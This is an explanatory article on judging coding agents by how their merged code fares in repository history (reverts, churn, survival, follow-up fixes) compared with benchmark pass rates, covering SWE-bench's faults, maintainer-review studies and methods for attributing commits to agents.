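# Evaluating coding agents through repository history rather than benchmark pass rates

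## What does it mean to judge a coding agent by its repository history?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a software project's files, runs tools such as test suites, and submits changes with some autonomy. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Cognition's Devin. Developers usually compare agents by pass rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks on which the agent's code passes the tests. Those tests run once, when the agent has just written the code, but a project that accepts the code then has to maintain it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by the software engineer Barry Boehm that puts maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software.

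Another way to judge a coding agent is to look at a project's repository history, which records which changes people accepted, undid, rewrote or repaired, and when. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected 932,791 sets of changes that five coding agents had proposed to 116,211 GitHub projects by August 2025. One question they suggest studying with the dataset is which changes reach production and stay there without anyone reverting them or rushing out a fix.

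### What a repository records

A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. On GitHub, a program called Git keeps that history. As Git's *About Version Control* explains, the program lets developers restore an earlier version of one file or the whole project, compare versions, and find out who introduced a problem and when.

A repository's history consists of commits, each a saved set of changes to one or more files. According to GitHub's *Commits*, each commit has a unique identifier, the time, the name of whoever made the change, and a short message describing it. Git records the author of a change separately from the committer, the person who last applied it, so one commit can include two different names.

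A diff shows the lines removed and added between two versions of a file. In an example from Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, a version number changes from 0.1.0 to 0.1.1, and Git reports one deletion and one insertion. Replacing the line with something entirely different would produce the same count, so a measure based on line counts can't distinguish the two edits unless the researcher corrects for this.

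Developers rarely work directly on the main version of a project. They open a branch, a separate line of development where they can make commits without affecting anyone else's work. When the work is ready, they open a pull request (PR), which proposes adding the branch's changes to the main version. The PR's page gathers the description, discussion, commits, automated test results and full diff, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. Other people review the diff by reading it, commenting and asking for corrections. A maintainer then either merges the PR, making its changes part of the project, or closes it without merging. Most measures in this field cover the period starting at the merge.

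The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file and who wrote that commit. The Git manual warns that the output contains nothing about lines that have since been deleted or replaced. Suppose an agent wrote 1,000 lines last spring and developers have replaced 900 of them. Running `git blame` today would attribute the remaining 100 lines to the agent and omit the other 900. To measure how long code lasts, a researcher has to start at the merge and follow the lines forward. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, did this for 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They replayed the later diffs to find the commit that first changed or removed each line, then checked the answer with `git blame`.

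A repository's history shows a problem only if somebody responds to it with a commit or a comment. Without that response, the history does not show a crash on a customer's phone, a wrong bill, or an afternoon that a developer lost to a confusing function.

### From task to merged pull request

Coding agents work in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. It can also commit the result if the user asks.

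Copilot's cloud agent does more of the steps on its own. A developer assigns it an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent then creates a branch, opens a draft PR linked to the issue, pushes commits as it works and finally requests a review. The reviewer may ask for changes. In an example from Li and colleagues, Copilot responded to a reviewer's comment with a follow-up commit and a reply.

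The two arrangements leave different evidence of who wrote a change. Copilot's agent can open only one PR for each task, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, so each PR can be matched to one task and one agent. Someone using Claude Code in a terminal can rewrite half of the agent's work by hand before committing anything, and the commit will not show who typed which line. Claude Code adds a credit for the agent to commits and PRs, but users can change or remove it. Attribution means using this kind of evidence to decide whether an agent or a person wrote a change. Below, agent code means code added by a commit or merged PR that the record attributes to a coding agent.

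By the time a change is merged, the agent has often run the tests, the project's automated checks have run, and in many projects a person has approved the diff. The defects that repository history can reveal are mostly the ones that got past all of these steps.

### Reliability, maintainability and productivity

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as "continuity of correct service". The definition in arc42's catalogue of software qualities adds that the product must perform specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. It also notes that software does not wear out. If a program that worked yesterday fails today, the cause is a fault that was already there or a change in something around it.

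As a working definition, agent code is reliable if it does what people intended, keeps doing so, and does not need repair. Avižienis and colleagues say a service fails when it departs from its specification, or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A test suite is at best a partial specification of what people intended, so code can pass every test and still be unreliable.

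Maintainability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the "ability to undergo modifications and repairs", is different from reliability. A payroll routine that has produced correct payslips for ten years is reliable, but if its code is so tangled that nobody dares to edit it, it is hard to maintain. Repository history mixes the two properties, because code that people are afraid to edit collects few changes, as reliable code does.

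Productivity is how much work gets done for a given amount of time or effort. The figures GitHub gives organisations using Copilot's agent mostly measure this: the number of PRs created, the number merged, and the median time to merge. Xia and Miller object to judging agents by merged PRs, lines written or tokens consumed (the units of text a model processes), because such counts reveal little about how a change behaves as the project evolves. An agent that doubled the number of merged PRs would score very well on them even if it also tripled the number of repairs.

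### One pull request over six months

An invented example shows how the measures differ. In the repository for an online bookshop's checkout code, a developer assigns an agent an issue to let customers enter discount codes and combine two codes on one order. The agent opens a PR with two commits, one adding 75 lines for the codes and one adding 25 for combining them. The tests pass, a reviewer approves, and a maintainer merges the PR.

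On day 10, a developer adds gift cards to the shop and rewrites 12 of the 75 lines, which had no defects, so that the checkout can handle both gift cards and discounts. On day 18, a customer whose discount is worth more than the books in the basket sees a negative total, and a developer corrects 3 lines. This is a corrective change, meaning one that repairs a defect. It is also a follow-up fix, because it is a later PR that repairs something the original PR introduced. On day 80, the shop discovers that customers are combining codes to buy books below cost, so a maintainer reverts the second commit, which removes its 25 lines. A revert is a later change that undoes an earlier one, and this one is partial because the rest of the PR stays in place. When observation ends on day 180, 60 of the original 100 lines are untouched.

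| Measure | Plain meaning | Result for the bookshop's PR |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of set tasks on which the agent's code passes the tests | One success on day 0, whatever happens later |
| Revert rate | Share of merged changes that a later change undoes | One revert if partial reverts count, otherwise none |
| Churn | How much code people add, change or delete over a period | 15 of the 100 lines changed by day 30, and 40 changed or deleted by day 90 |
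| Survival | Time from merge until someone first changes or deletes a line | A curve that starts at 100% and drops to 88% on day 10, 85% on day 18 and 60% on day 80 |
| Bug-fix count | Number of later changes that repair a defect | One, or two if the revert counts as a repair |

Several of these results depend on the researcher's decisions. A study that followed each PR for only 30 days would find no revert. Xia and Miller group reverts with bug fixes and security fixes as corrective maintenance, and under that rule the PR needed two corrective changes covering 28 lines. A study that counted only bug fixes would find one change covering 3 lines. If the developer's message on day 18 read "Handle discounts larger than the basket", a search for the word "fix" would miss the repair.

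Churn and survival both give the gift-card work four times the weight of the bug fix, because the gift-card work changed 12 lines and the bug fix changed 3. The 60 remaining lines have lasted at least 180 days, but nobody can know how much longer they will last. Statisticians call this problem censoring, and survival methods exist largely to deal with it.

Whether the PR was reliable is partly a matter of judgement. The negative total counts against it, because the code did something nobody intended and needed repair. The gift-card edit is irrelevant. The revert is harder to judge, because the agent built what the issue asked for and the request itself was the mistake. By the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, the service still failed, because the specification did not describe what the shop needed. How much that counts against the agent depends on whether we expect a programmer, human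 or AI, to question a bad request.

### Why every measure is a proxy

All five measures in the table are proxies for reliability, which nobody can observe directly, so they count something else in its place. They go wrong mainly because code often changes for good reasons and bad code can sit untouched.

Avižienis and colleagues use "maintenance" to mean every modification made while a system is in use, including repairs. Xia and Miller sort the modifications that aren't repairs into adapting code to updated dependencies (the outside packages it relies on), extending or improving it, tidying it to prevent later trouble, and managing releases and builds. In their data, later commits changed or deleted about 24% of the lines written by agents and 34% of those written by humans during the observation period. Bug-fixing commits account for a small part of that, having changed 4.0% of agent lines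 and 2.7% of human lines by 180 days after merge.

Agent code looks better than human code when judged by raw survival, but worse when judged by bug fixes. The raw survival figures somewhat overstate the agents' advantage, because agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. Once Xia and Miller allowed for the project and the type of file, they found no significant difference in how fast people changed the two kinds of code overall, but agent lines still received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate. An evaluator who looked only at survival would have missed the difference that bears most directly on reliability.

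Faults that nobody has triggered are harder to deal with. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error. Suppose that one of the bookshop's 60 surviving lines crashes on any discount code that expires on 29 February. Until the shop issues such a code, the line counts as a success under every measure in the table. Lines also survive because no customer uses the feature, or because the developers have abandoned the project. Xia and Miller's sample excludes abandoned projects because they admitted only projects with at least ten commits a month over the previous six months.

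Counting bug fixes has a related weakness, because somebody has to notice a bug before anyone can fix it. If two shops run identical code and one has a hundred times as many customers, the busier shop will probably record more fixes. A high count can therefore reflect heavy use or careful maintainers as well as poor code.

For these reasons, a figure such as 60% survival means little by itself. Researchers compare agent code with a baseline of code that the record attributes to people, preferably in the same project, where both kinds of code face the same users and maintainers. This baseline includes AI-written code that people pasted in without disclosing it, so Xia and Miller expect the measured differences between agents and people to be smaller than the real ones.

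Published comparisons of how long agent and human code last still conflict. Rahman and colleagues describe studies in which agent code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or less long, and they identify nine measurement choices that could explain the conflict, including the unit of analysis. In the bookshop example, 60% of the lines survive to day 180, but a study that tracks whole PRs and stops the clock at the first edit would record the PR as surviving only until the gift-card edit on day 10.

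## What does a benchmark pass rate measure, and what does it miss?

Pass rates avoid most of these disputes over measurement because every agent attempts the same tasks and is graded by the same tests. Some of their weaknesses are faults in particular benchmarks, which better tasks and grading can fix. Others exist because a benchmark run ends when the agent submits its code.

### How a SWE-bench task works

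The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. It pairs merged PRs with the GitHub issues they resolved and, according to the research group Epoch AI, includes only PRs that also changed the project's tests. Many published scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset released in 2024. To choose them, OpenAI had three software engineers independently check each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

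For each task, the agent receives the project as it was before the fix, along with the text of the issue, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches changes that break something else. The agent succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

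In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI describes how it runs the tasks as an outside evaluator. The model works in a container without network access, running commands and editing files in a loop until it submits an answer or exceeds its token limit. Epoch AI also deletes all Git history from after the issue, since the model could otherwise look up the human solution there.

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators distinguish two kinds of pass rate. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them passed, the usual estimate for that task is:

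pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all failed. With 3 passes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Suppose two agents each make 10 attempts at every task. The first passes 3 of the 10 on every task, while the second passes all 10 on 30% of the tasks and none on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but the first has a pass@5 of 92% and the second has a pass@5 of 30%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five attempts succeeded. Pass@1 is more useful to a maintainer who receives one PR and has no hidden tests to run on it.

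### What the design does well

A benchmark holds the tasks constant. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools, environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly. The models and issues were the same, so the improvement came from the setup. Such a clean comparison is seldom possible with repository history, because developers choose which agent gets which job.

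In practice, the control is slightly looser because results do not always cover all 500 tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems, and it notes that the published results for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 477 and 489 tasks. The effect is probably small. On one leaderboard, leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

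Benchmarks are also fast. An evaluator can test a new model without waiting for anyone to use its code, whereas Xia and Miller's survival study drew on a year of commits. In that time, newer models are likely to replace many of those that wrote the code.

### Faulty tests and leaked solutions

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. That is 16% of the benchmark, which already exceeds Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

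The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a PR that fixed three.

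Faults like these make agents look worse than they are, while leaked solutions make them look better. The projects are public, and many developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to try to draw out details they could only have memorised. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

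The two faults also interact, because a model that has memorized the answer can pass an unfair test that a more skilled programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue never explicitly requested. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the Django web framework had introduced it. A higher score on such a task may therefore reflect exposure to the benchmark more than ability.

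OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It audited SWE-Bench Pro after leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by humans found 200 broken tasks, and that software engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

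For reliability, the most worrying fault in SWE-Bench Pro is low test coverage, because it lets incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified it as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI traces many of the benchmark's faults to the fact that its tasks come from pull requests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to make them accept other correct solutions.

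These faults can be fixed, at least in principle. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It would include audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### When maintainers review code that passed

A project may reject code even if it passes sound tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 agent-written PRs as if deciding whether to merge them. The PRs came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or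 an AI had written a change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written PRs that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for disagreement between reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. A model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After the adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent PRs that passed the tests. On average across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the similarly adjusted pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and maintainers accepted only a third to a half as many changes as passed the tests.

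The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting passing code: the change failed to resolve the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are reliability failures. Poor quality mostly affects maintainability, and a project could merge a clumsy but correct fix without ever having to repair it. The rejections therefore do not show that half of the passing code was defective.

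METR made the review easier for the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. But the agents were also at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and could not respond to comments, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

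The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for current models. METR found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But when it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

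Merge decisions also evidently depend partly on who reviews the code. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had already accepted, although they judged around 85% of those changes to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

### Benchmarks that grade for merging

Cognition, the maker of Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less serious ones, such as readability. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other solution receives a weighted score for the requirements it meets. Each model attempts every task five times, and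 the published score is the average at the model's best reasoning setting.

Some of the grading methods address the faults that OpenAI found. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names an agent has chosen, so that a correct fix doesn't fail just because it lacks a function called `get_annotation`. The graders also run the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the problem. Other checks limit which files and how many lines the agent may change.

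A task in a C++ project asks for a single function that handles every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. The maintainer still made this a blocker because the code assumes that the function will always write to the error output. If somebody later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

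That requirement rests on a prediction about maintenance, which may well be right but which the benchmark cannot test. If nobody ever changes how the project handles warnings, the shortcut will cause no problems.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with tasks from 55% more repositories and 43% more blocking requirements. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. These were the scores Cognition published at launch, beside the same models' scores on the previous version:

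| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

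These are weighted scores, so 45.5% does not mean that Opus 5.5 produced mergeable code on 45.5% of the tasks. The models' ranking also depends on what the benchmark requires. SWE-2 came third on the old version and sixth on the new one.

While preparing the tasks, Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the solutions that the projects had merged. In one case an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in a project's existing code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A maintainer's approval is stronger evidence than passing tests, but maintainers still make that judgement before the code has been used much.

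When Cognition launched FrontierCode, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, so that they would not leak into training data. This protects the scores but makes them hard for outsiders to audit, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info". Private tasks are therefore hard to reconcile with the audit trail Ganhotra wants, unless the benchmark's owner lets independent reviewers see them.

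Another way to prevent leaks is to use code that was never public. Specific Labs licensed private codebases from working businesses for its *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) and set tasks such as correcting billing and calculating taxes. The best result was 38.8%, from the model Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. The tasks are closer to what companies need than a typical SWE-bench task, but there are only ten, so each is worth ten percentage points. Specific Labs ran every task many times, which reduces the effect of luck on each one but doesn't make the ten more representative.

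### What a single run cannot observe

The earlier bookshop example shows which problems better benchmarks could catch. A hidden test with a discount larger than the basket would have caught the negative total before the merge, and a grader who valued thoroughness might have required such a test. The gift-card edit is different because the shop didn't decide to sell gift cards until after the merge. A benchmark could check whether the code looked easy to extend, but it could not show which extension the shop would want or how much work it would take.

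Tests based on the issue would not have prevented the later revert either, because the flaw was in the request and emerged only when customers used the codes. Benchmark solutions never reach real customers, so a benchmark can't reveal this kind of mistake.

Benchmark designers could imitate some of how a real project develops by giving an agent a series of requests in one repository. Each request would build on the agent's previous code, and the designers would rerun all earlier tests after every step. An agent that wrote tangled code at the start would then have to work with it. This would test maintainability far better than a single task does, but the designers would still have to write the requests in advance. In a real project, the next request often depends on how people used the last feature, and people often edit code they did not write.

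It is also hard to build a benchmark that represents the tasks users assign. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mostly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Private codebases and vaguer requests bring a benchmark closer to ordinary work, but any fixed set of tasks still relies on a guess about what people will ask for. As agents improve, developers may give them larger and riskier jobs, so an agent could score higher on the benchmark while causing more problems in use.

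The most direct way to test whether pass rates predict reliability would be to follow the merged PRs of several agents with known scores, in the same repositories over the same period, and see whether the higher-scoring agents needed fewer follow-up fixes. None of the studies described here did this. METR came closest, but its maintainers made hypothetical decisions in private copies of the repositories, so the agents' code never went into use. The studies therefore don't show whether agents with higher pass rates also write code that needs fewer repairs.

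It would be difficult to test well whether benchmark scores predict how long an agent's merged code lasts. Li and colleagues' AIDev dataset covers five agents, and with only five data points even a correlation of 0.8 would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researcher would need many more agents, or would have to treat each model version separately and work out which version wrote each PR. Reviewers would also affect the result by rejecting some bad code before it is merged. If they caught most of a weaker agent's mistakes, its merged code could last as well as a stronger agent's, and benchmark scores would seem to predict nothing even though the stronger agent had scored higher.

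## How can anyone tell which code an agent wrote?

To compare merged agent code with human code, a researcher first has to tell them apart. Git alone isn't enough, because it records whatever name the developer has configured, and an agent running on that developer's computer often commits under the same name. Researchers therefore search for other traces. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used 196 search rules to look for 63 agents.

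Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, tested four types of trace on an index of more than 180 million repositories, using snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They checked 495 matches by hand to estimate each method's precision, the share of its matches that are correct:

| Trace | Example | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
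|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | A commit by Devin's own account | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | Not checked | 92.0% |

A precise method can still miss most of the code that agents wrote. Nobody has a complete list of that code, so the two researchers could only compare the methods with one another.

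### What each trace catches and misses

Some agents have their own accounts, and a commit or PR from one of these is the clearest evidence available. Searching by account misses agents that work under a developer's name. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits with Claude Code's address in the author field. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the account search found only 3.3% of the known commits.

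Branch names identify some of the agents that have no account. Codex usually starts its branch names with `codex/`, and Copilot and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) have similar prefixes. Robbes and colleagues checked 398 PRs that their rules had flagged and found one false positive. However, users can change Codex's prefix, and the method works only when the agent's work goes through a PR. It also doesn't show which commits within a PR the agent wrote. Robbes and colleagues count every commit by the PR's author as AI-assisted, including any that the author typed by hand.

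A co-author trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". Most of the Claude Code commits that the account search missed had a trailer or similar signature. But some projects instruct agents never to sign a commit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 40% of projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits, although some of those projects may have set up an agent without using it.

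Small differences in wording can also make a search miss commits. Khosravani and Mockus first searched the October 2025 snapshot for "Generated by Replit", the name of a service for building apps, and found four commits. After they added another phrase that Replit uses, they found 312,705. Aider, an open-source agent, instead adds a suffix to the developer's name, and a search for that suffix in the December 2024 snapshot found 25,215 commits by 355 developers. Searching for authors named "Claude" was unreliable because some people have that name.

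Configuration files contain settings or instructions for an agent. They can reveal agents that leave no trace in commits. For example, the December 2024 snapshot contained Cursor's file in 28,909 projects but no commits attributable to Cursor. But the files show only that somebody prepared a project for an agent, not which lines it wrote. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in April 2026, 63.6% also had a commit with a Claude signature. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent configuration files keep all of those files out of the repository. One common file, `AGENTS.md`, began with Codex, but dozens of agents now use it, so it no longer identifies a particular agent.

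Style is the only one of these traces that could expose an agent whose user has removed every label. Robbes and colleagues suggest looking for emojis and unusually thorough commit messages, and training detectors on commits with known labels. They warn that new models may write differently and make a detector obsolete. Unlabelled agent code may also differ from the labelled code used to train the detector. And if a detector treats long-winded code as a sign of AI, a study that relies on it will find that agents write long-winded code, whether or not they do.

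Even a correct label may not identify the model. Copilot can run models from several companies, and its traces don't show which one wrote a change.

### AIDev and the missing commits

Many studies use AIDev, the dataset of agent PRs introduced earlier, instead of building their own detector. It labels most PRs by the branch prefix or the account that opened them, and identifies Claude Code by a co-author line in the PR's description. Li and colleagues also provide a subset of 33,596 PRs from projects with more than 100 stars, including the reviews, comments and diffs needed to study code quality.

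About 87% of the PRs in AIDev come from Codex. The first two columns of figures below show that this reflects how developers used Codex more than how widely they used it. The last column shows the merged agent PRs that *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) kept after selecting established projects with both agent and human PRs.

| Agent | PRs in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 census | Merged PRs kept by Rahman and colleagues |
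|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 | 491 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 | 492 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 | 44 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 | 412 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 | 31 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute the near-absence of Codex and Cursor from commits to squash merges, which combine all of a PR's commits into one new commit and can lose the agent's name. Claude Code is easier to find in commits than in PRs. According to Robbes and colleagues, its workflow did not include PRs until 29 September 2025, almost two months after AIDev's cutoff. In the period AIDev covers, the commit search found 7,102 projects using Claude Code, and AIDev had missed 79% of them.

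The choice of trace also affects the kind of work a study examines. Khosravani and Mockus compared Devin's PRs with its direct commits. Among changes whose titles followed a standard labelling convention, new features made up 45% of PRs and 21% of commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of PRs and 46% of commits. The PRs and commits came from different sets of projects, which may explain part of the difference. A researcher who used only one source would still get a misleading picture of what developers ask Devin to do.

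AIDev's size can therefore make its coverage seem broader than it is. Rahman and colleagues could learn very little about Claude Code because their filtered sample had only 31 of its PRs, and the dataset includes none of the models released since August 2025.

### When people and agents share a change

A label on a PR applies to the whole PR, but several people and agents may have worked on it. Suppose the bookshop's developer had noticed the negative total during review and pushed a correction to the agent's branch. AIDev would still label the PR as the agent's, and a study would count the developer's correction as the agent's work. After a squash merge, `git blame` might show a single author for all the lines.

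Rahman and colleagues audited a random sample of 325 merged agent PRs from AIDev to find out how often people and agents both contribute to the same PR. The first author read the commits that changed source code and judged who had made the substantive changes, ignoring edits such as spacing changes. A second person independently judged 100 of the PRs, and the two agreed closely.

| Who made the substantive changes | Share of the 325 PRs |
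|---|---|
| Only the agent | 67.1% |
| Both the agent and a person | 21.8% |
| Only a person | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 4.9% |

An agent made substantive changes in 88.9% of the PRs that AIDev labels as agent-written. But in more than a quarter of the labeled PRs, the agent didn't write all the code. The labels are more accurate for Devin. Among the audited PRs that also met the study's other criteria, Devin made substantive changes in 98.4% of its PRs, compared with 82.8% for the four agents that developers supervise more closely.

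The auditors could not see edits developers made before committing, or code they pasted from a chatbot, so the true share of mixed PRs is probably higher than 21.8%.

In their later study, Rahman and colleagues checked 200 PRs that AIDev lists as human. They estimated that 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 8.9%. This likely underestimates AI use, which often leaves no trace.

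Another 21.0% of the supposedly human PRs came from older automation bots, many of which update a project's dependencies. These bots matter if a study counts PRs but hardly at all if it counts lines, since bots wrote only 676 of the 378,756 lines in the full sample's human baseline.

### Disclosed and silent agents

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, looked for hidden agents on a larger scale. They collected 349,156 PRs from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure-as-code files, which describe servers, networks and access permissions so that software can set them up automatically.

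The study classed an agent as disclosed if it had opened the PR itself or if the PR's own details carried its signature. It classed an agent as silent if those details didn't reveal an agent but at least one commit did, so a search of PRs alone would miss silent agents. The remaining PRs came from automation bots or from people whose work showed no sign of an agent.

Silent agents accounted for 8.0% of all PRs and disclosed agents for 3.1%. If a researcher had relied on the PRs' own details and then removed the automation bots, 12.3% of the supposedly human PRs would have contained agent work.

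Disclosed and silent agents also had different merge rates. Maintainers merged 87.4% of silent-agent PRs, 78.9% of human PRs and 76.3% of disclosed-agent PRs. The rate for silent agents is high partly because the projects where people use them merge more PRs of every kind. Within the same project, and after allowing for factors such as the size of the change, maintainers merged silent-agent PRs 4.0 percentage points less often than human PRs, and disclosed-agent PRs 10.4 points less often.

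The same tool can appear on both sides of this divide. Maintainers merged 86.6% of Copilot's PRs when a developer submitted the agent's commits, but 70.3% when Copilot opened the PR itself. Barrak and colleagues suggest that a visible agent may attract closer scrutiny or work with less supervision. They also note that developers may choose which of an agent's changes to submit. The data can't separate these explanations, but a study limited to disclosed agents would understate Copilot's merge rate. Developers also have a reason to remove labels if anyone scores their agents, because doing so could make the results look better.

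### How mislabelling changes a comparison

Suppose 6% of agent code needs repair and 4% of human code does, a ratio of 1.5. If agents actually wrote half of the code labelled human, the measured repair rate for human code would be 5%. The measured ratio would then be 6 to 5, or 1.2, so a 50% difference would look like a 20% difference.

More generally, if R is the true ratio and c is the share of the human baseline that agents wrote:

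observed ratio = R / (1 + c(R − 1))

If the true ratio is 1.5 and agents wrote 5.5% of the baseline, as Rahman and colleagues estimated for AIDev, the observed ratio would be 1.46. It would be 1.41 at the infrastructure study's 12.3%, and 1.07 if agents had written 80%. A smaller difference is also harder to detect. Distinguishing 6% from 5% takes more than four times as many PRs as distinguishing 6% from 4%.

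Mistakes in the agent group shrink the ratio too. The audit found that people wrote all the code in 6.2% of the agent PRs, and another 21.8% were mixed. If people wrote half the code in the mixed PRs, and 5.5% of the baseline was hidden agent code, a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as about 1.38. Errors of this size would make a real difference look smaller but would not hide it.

The formula assumes that hidden agent code needs repair as often as labelled agent code, which may be wrong. Developers who submit an agent's work under their own names might check it more carefully. If only 3% of the hidden code needed repair and it made up half of the baseline, the baseline's repair rate would fall to 3.5% and the observed ratio would rise to 1.71. Like Xia and Miller, Barrak and colleagues expect hidden agent use to shrink the measured difference, which is more likely than widening it but not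 guaranteed.

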